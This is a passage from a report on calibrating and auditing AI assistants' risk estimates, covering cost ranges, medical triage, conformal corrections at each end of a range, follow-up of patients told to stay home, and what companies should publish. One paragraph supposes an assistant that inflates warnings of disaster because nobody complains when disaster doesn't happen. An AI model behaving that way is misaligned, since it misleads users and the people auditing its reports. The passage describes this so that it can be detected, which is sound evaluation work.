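|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 to $140,000 | 4 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Same amount at both ends | $61,000 to $149,000 | 3 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Each end separately | $75,000 to $171,000 | 1 of 19 | 1 of 19 |

The shared correction achieves the promised 80% coverage, but all the remaining misses are at the expensive end. Romano and colleagues proved that separate corrections limit the chance of a miss to 10% at each end. Separate corrections usually make the range wider, by about 13% on average for one method in their experiments on 11 datasets.

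Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, compared standard ranges with ranges corrected separately at each end, using simulated data with a long lower tail. The standard ranges contained the true value often enough overall, but the value fell below them too often and above them too rarely. Correcting each end separately fixed this but made the ranges slightly wider.

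For language models, the evidence so far covers only corrections that treat both ends of a range alike. Epstein and colleagues raised the coverage of their models' 99% ranges from about 65% to about 99% by moving both ends equally. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the answers to correct the rest, which brought most of their 95% ranges close to the target. They centred each corrected range on the model's own estimate, so where models guessed too low, as they did on health questions, the range had to grow downwards as well as upwards to reach the truth. Correcting each end separately should do better there, but neither study tried it.

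All these guarantees assume that the new case resembles the old ones as if it had been drawn at random from the same pool, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A correction based on roof repairs may be wrong for boilers, and one based on last year's bills may be too small after timber prices rise. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) shows how to correct each end separately within each group, so that roofs and boilers each get their own guarantee. Each group then needs at least nine past cases of its own before the method can set a 10% limit.

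### Auditing a claim about costs

When an assistant states how much worse one mistake would be than the other, no later outcome can confirm that ratio. Asking the patient afterwards can't confirm it either, because someone whose appendix has just burst may weigh the mistakes differently than she did the night before. The company can only check whether the ratio is consistent with the assistant's own advice.

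The auditor collects probabilities and recommendations separately, as in the diagnosis study. A stated cost ratio *R* implies an action threshold of 1/(1 + *R*), so the auditor calculates:

*agreement = recommendations on the correct side of that threshold / all recommendations*

Suppose an assistant states a ratio of 10, which implies a threshold of about 9%. Of 200 patients, it puts 120 above 9% but advises hospital for only 70 of them. It puts the other 80 below 9% and advises hospital for 4. Its advice agrees with its stated ratio in 146 of the 200 cases, or 73%. The direction of the 54 contradictions matters more than their number, because 50 are less cautious than the assistant claimed to be and 4 are more cautious.

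The choice of cases also matters. A patient with a 60% risk should go to hospital whether the ratio is 5 or 10, and one with a 1% risk should stay at home. The assistant's advice shows which of the two ratios it is using only when the patient's risk is between 9% and 17%. In a test full of obvious cases, the advice could agree almost perfectly with almost any ratio.

If agreement is poor, the company can have the assistant state the ratio that best fits the decisions it makes. Or, instead of letting the model decide, the company can apply a chosen threshold to the model's probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues suggest for hospitals.

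### Patients whose outcomes nobody sees

These checks need outcomes, and in triage the missing outcomes are mostly those of people told to stay at home. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with stomach pain, hospital doctors would discover the 100 false alarms, but the company might never hear about the 30 emergencies among the 780 people told to stay at home. A company that relied only on the outcomes it knew about would conclude that the assistant was too cautious and might make it send fewer people to hospital.

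To fill this gap, the company can follow up a random sample of the people who were told to stay at home. If it contacts 200 of the 780 and finds 8 emergencies, its best estimate of the false omission rate is 4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 8%. It has to keep trying to reach people who don't reply, because some may be in hospital. Cost estimates have a similar gap, because a company that receives a very high estimate may cancel the repair, and then nobody learns whether the estimate was too high.

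*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) describes a test for promising that the false omission rate is below some limit. The test calculates the chance of finding as few misses as were found, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the company traced all 780 people and found the 30 emergencies, a rate of 3.8%. If the true rate were 5%, there would be about an 8% chance of finding 30 or fewer. Messoudi and Mansar accept a 10% chance of a false promise, so this assistant would pass, but it would fail if they accepted only a 5% chance. The sample of 200 would fail in both cases.

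The test was tried on AI models that make quick yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a message. The false omission rate exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings when cut-offs were chosen without the test, compared with 7.8% when it was used. None of the tasks was medical, but taking a model's probabilities at face value would be the same mistake in medicine.

### Updates, double corrections and defensive pessimism

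A record of past errors describes the model that made them. When the company updates the model, it should stop quoting the old record until it has rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers. It should do the same when it changes the model's setup, such as by adding web search. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, access to web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%, while GPT-5.2 seemed to improve. A correction calculated without search would have been wrong for the two models that got worse.

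Conditions can also change gradually. Cuonzo and Deliu adapt an existing method that adjusts each end of the range after every outcome. A bill above the range raises the next upper end, and any other bill lowers it slightly, with steps sized to balance when one bill in ten is above the range. Over time, the miss rate at each end approaches its target even if conditions keep changing. But with the step size they used in simulations and a 10% target, their formula guarantees a miss rate within two percentage points of the target only after about 9,000 outcomes. Steps ten times as large would cut that to about 950, but the ranges would vary more from case to case.

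Users can make a good report worse by correcting for an error it already accounts for. Suppose the treasurer has heard that repair estimates usually run low and adds 50% to the recommended $152,000. The company would then hold $228,000 and lose about $1,290 on average, slightly more than if it had held $100,000 with no margin. To prevent this, the example report states that the $152,000 already includes a margin. A company could test whether this statement works by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how much the two halves set aside.

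An assistant could also start warning of disaster every time, because nobody complains when disaster doesn't happen. The checks can catch this if the company looks for too few misses as well as too many. If an assistant gave $400,000 as the 90th percentile for the roof, almost no bills would exceed it, when one in ten should. Its expected pinball loss would be about 28,900, more than twice the 13,300 for the honest figure of $190,000. Warnings in words are harder to score, but an assistant that always warns that things could be worse will do no better than the fixed rule in the sign test.

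Companies may create this problem by telling a model to be more careful. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46%. Their scenarios had no real outcomes, so no one can tell whether the lower estimates were more accurate. A company should count a model's errors before giving it an instruction like this, and count them again afterwards.

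### What the company should publish

An assistant can describe the current case, but it can't determine how often similar answers have been wrong unless it is given a record of past results, for which the company is responsible.

| | In each answer | In the company's published record |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "The chance of an emergency is about 15%." | How often people who were told 10% to 20% had an emergency |
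| Direction | "That is too low if you have had recent surgery." | Under-triage and over-triage rates for each type of complaint |
| Range | "There is a one-in-ten chance that the bill is above $190,000." | Miss rates at each end, with the number of resolved cases |
| Costs | "I'm treating a missed emergency as 10 times as bad as a wasted evening." | The cost ratio that best fits the model's decisions, and the share of decisions it explains |

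Each figure in the record needs a model version and a date. For triage, the company should also publish the share of people told to stay at home whom it traced, because a low miss rate is weak evidence if it traced very few of them. Yamin and colleagues recommend reporting the whole trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits, so that a hospital with different priorities can see how the model would perform under those priorities. For patients, the company could have the assistant quote the figure that applies to them, such as the false omission rate for people with similar symptoms.

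The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk and requires the instructions for high-risk systems to declare their accuracy and how the provider measured it. It doesn't specifically require separate rates for under-triage and over-triage, so a provider could presumably comply with one overall accuracy figure, like the one that hid ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies. The listing also depends on a system's intended use, so a general chatbot whose maker says it isn't for triage may fall outside it, even if millions of people use it that way.
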